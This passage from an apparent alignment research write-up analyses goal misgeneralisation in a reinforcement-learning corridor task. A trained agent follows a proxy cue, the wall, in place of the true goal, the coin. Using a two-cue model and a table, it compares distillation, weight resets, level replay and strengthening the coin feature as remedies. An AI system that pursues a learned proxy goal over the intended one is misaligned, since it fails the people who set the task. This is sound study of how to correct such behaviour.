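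Blocking in the two-cue model, where the actor learned the wall cue before the coin appeared, is a case of the second kind. A student trained only on the later data, with both cues, would undo the blocking. But when the cues conflict, the probability of heading for the wall would fall only from 0.9998 to 0.9994, so the student would still follow the proxy.

Copying the teacher on more varied data doesn't necessarily help. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how well distilled policies generalise, and recommends distilling into an ensemble of students using as much data from the training environments as possible. The paper's ensembles generalised significantly better than the original agent. If the teacher follows a proxy, however, additional conflict states are labelled with the wrong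 actions. A student trained on many of them gets clear evidence that it should follow the wall and ignore the coin, so it copies the proxy more faithfully.

Resets discard learned behaviour as well as features. Nikishin and colleagues counter primacy bias by periodically reinitialising part of the agent and retraining it on stored experience. Resetting a softmax actor's output head makes its policy nearly uniform, which restores a strong gradient and increases exploration. Stored experience could help here because it may include visits to the coin from before the actor settled. PPO normally discards such data after each round, so a reset PPO agent would have to encounter the conflicts again.

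### The remedies compared in the corridor

The two-cue model can be used to compare these remedies on a saturated actor with a proxy. The actor starts at p = 0.999 in ordinary states and strongly prefers the wall in conflicts. Level replay can raise the share of conflicts, for instance from 1% to 50%. Transfer from the critic can strengthen the coin feature, here by a factor of three, if the critic has learned to track the coin. A reset returns the actor's weights to zero. The table shows how long the exact gradient takes to make the actor prefer the coin in conflicts.

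| Change to the actor | No conflicts | 1% conflicts | Half conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Over 4 million time units | 62 |
| Weights reset | Never | Over 4 million | From the first update |
| Coin feature strengthened | Never | 400 | 8 |
| Coin feature strengthened and weights reset | Never | From the first update | From the first update |

A reset on its own helps only when conflicts are common, because with 1% conflicts the actor learns the proxy again. Strengthening the coin feature helps even when conflicts are rare, because it makes the two cues equally strong. Ordinary states then no longer widen the wall's lead over the coin, and each conflict reduces it. Real networks probably need less time than the model predicts.

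Without conflicts in training, an actor that is unchanged or only reset still heads for the wall almost every time. An actor that gets the stronger coin feature but keeps its old weights heads for the wall in 98% of conflicts. If it is also reset, it chooses the wall and the coin equally often, because the cues are equally strong and its rewards would have been the same if the wall had been the goal.
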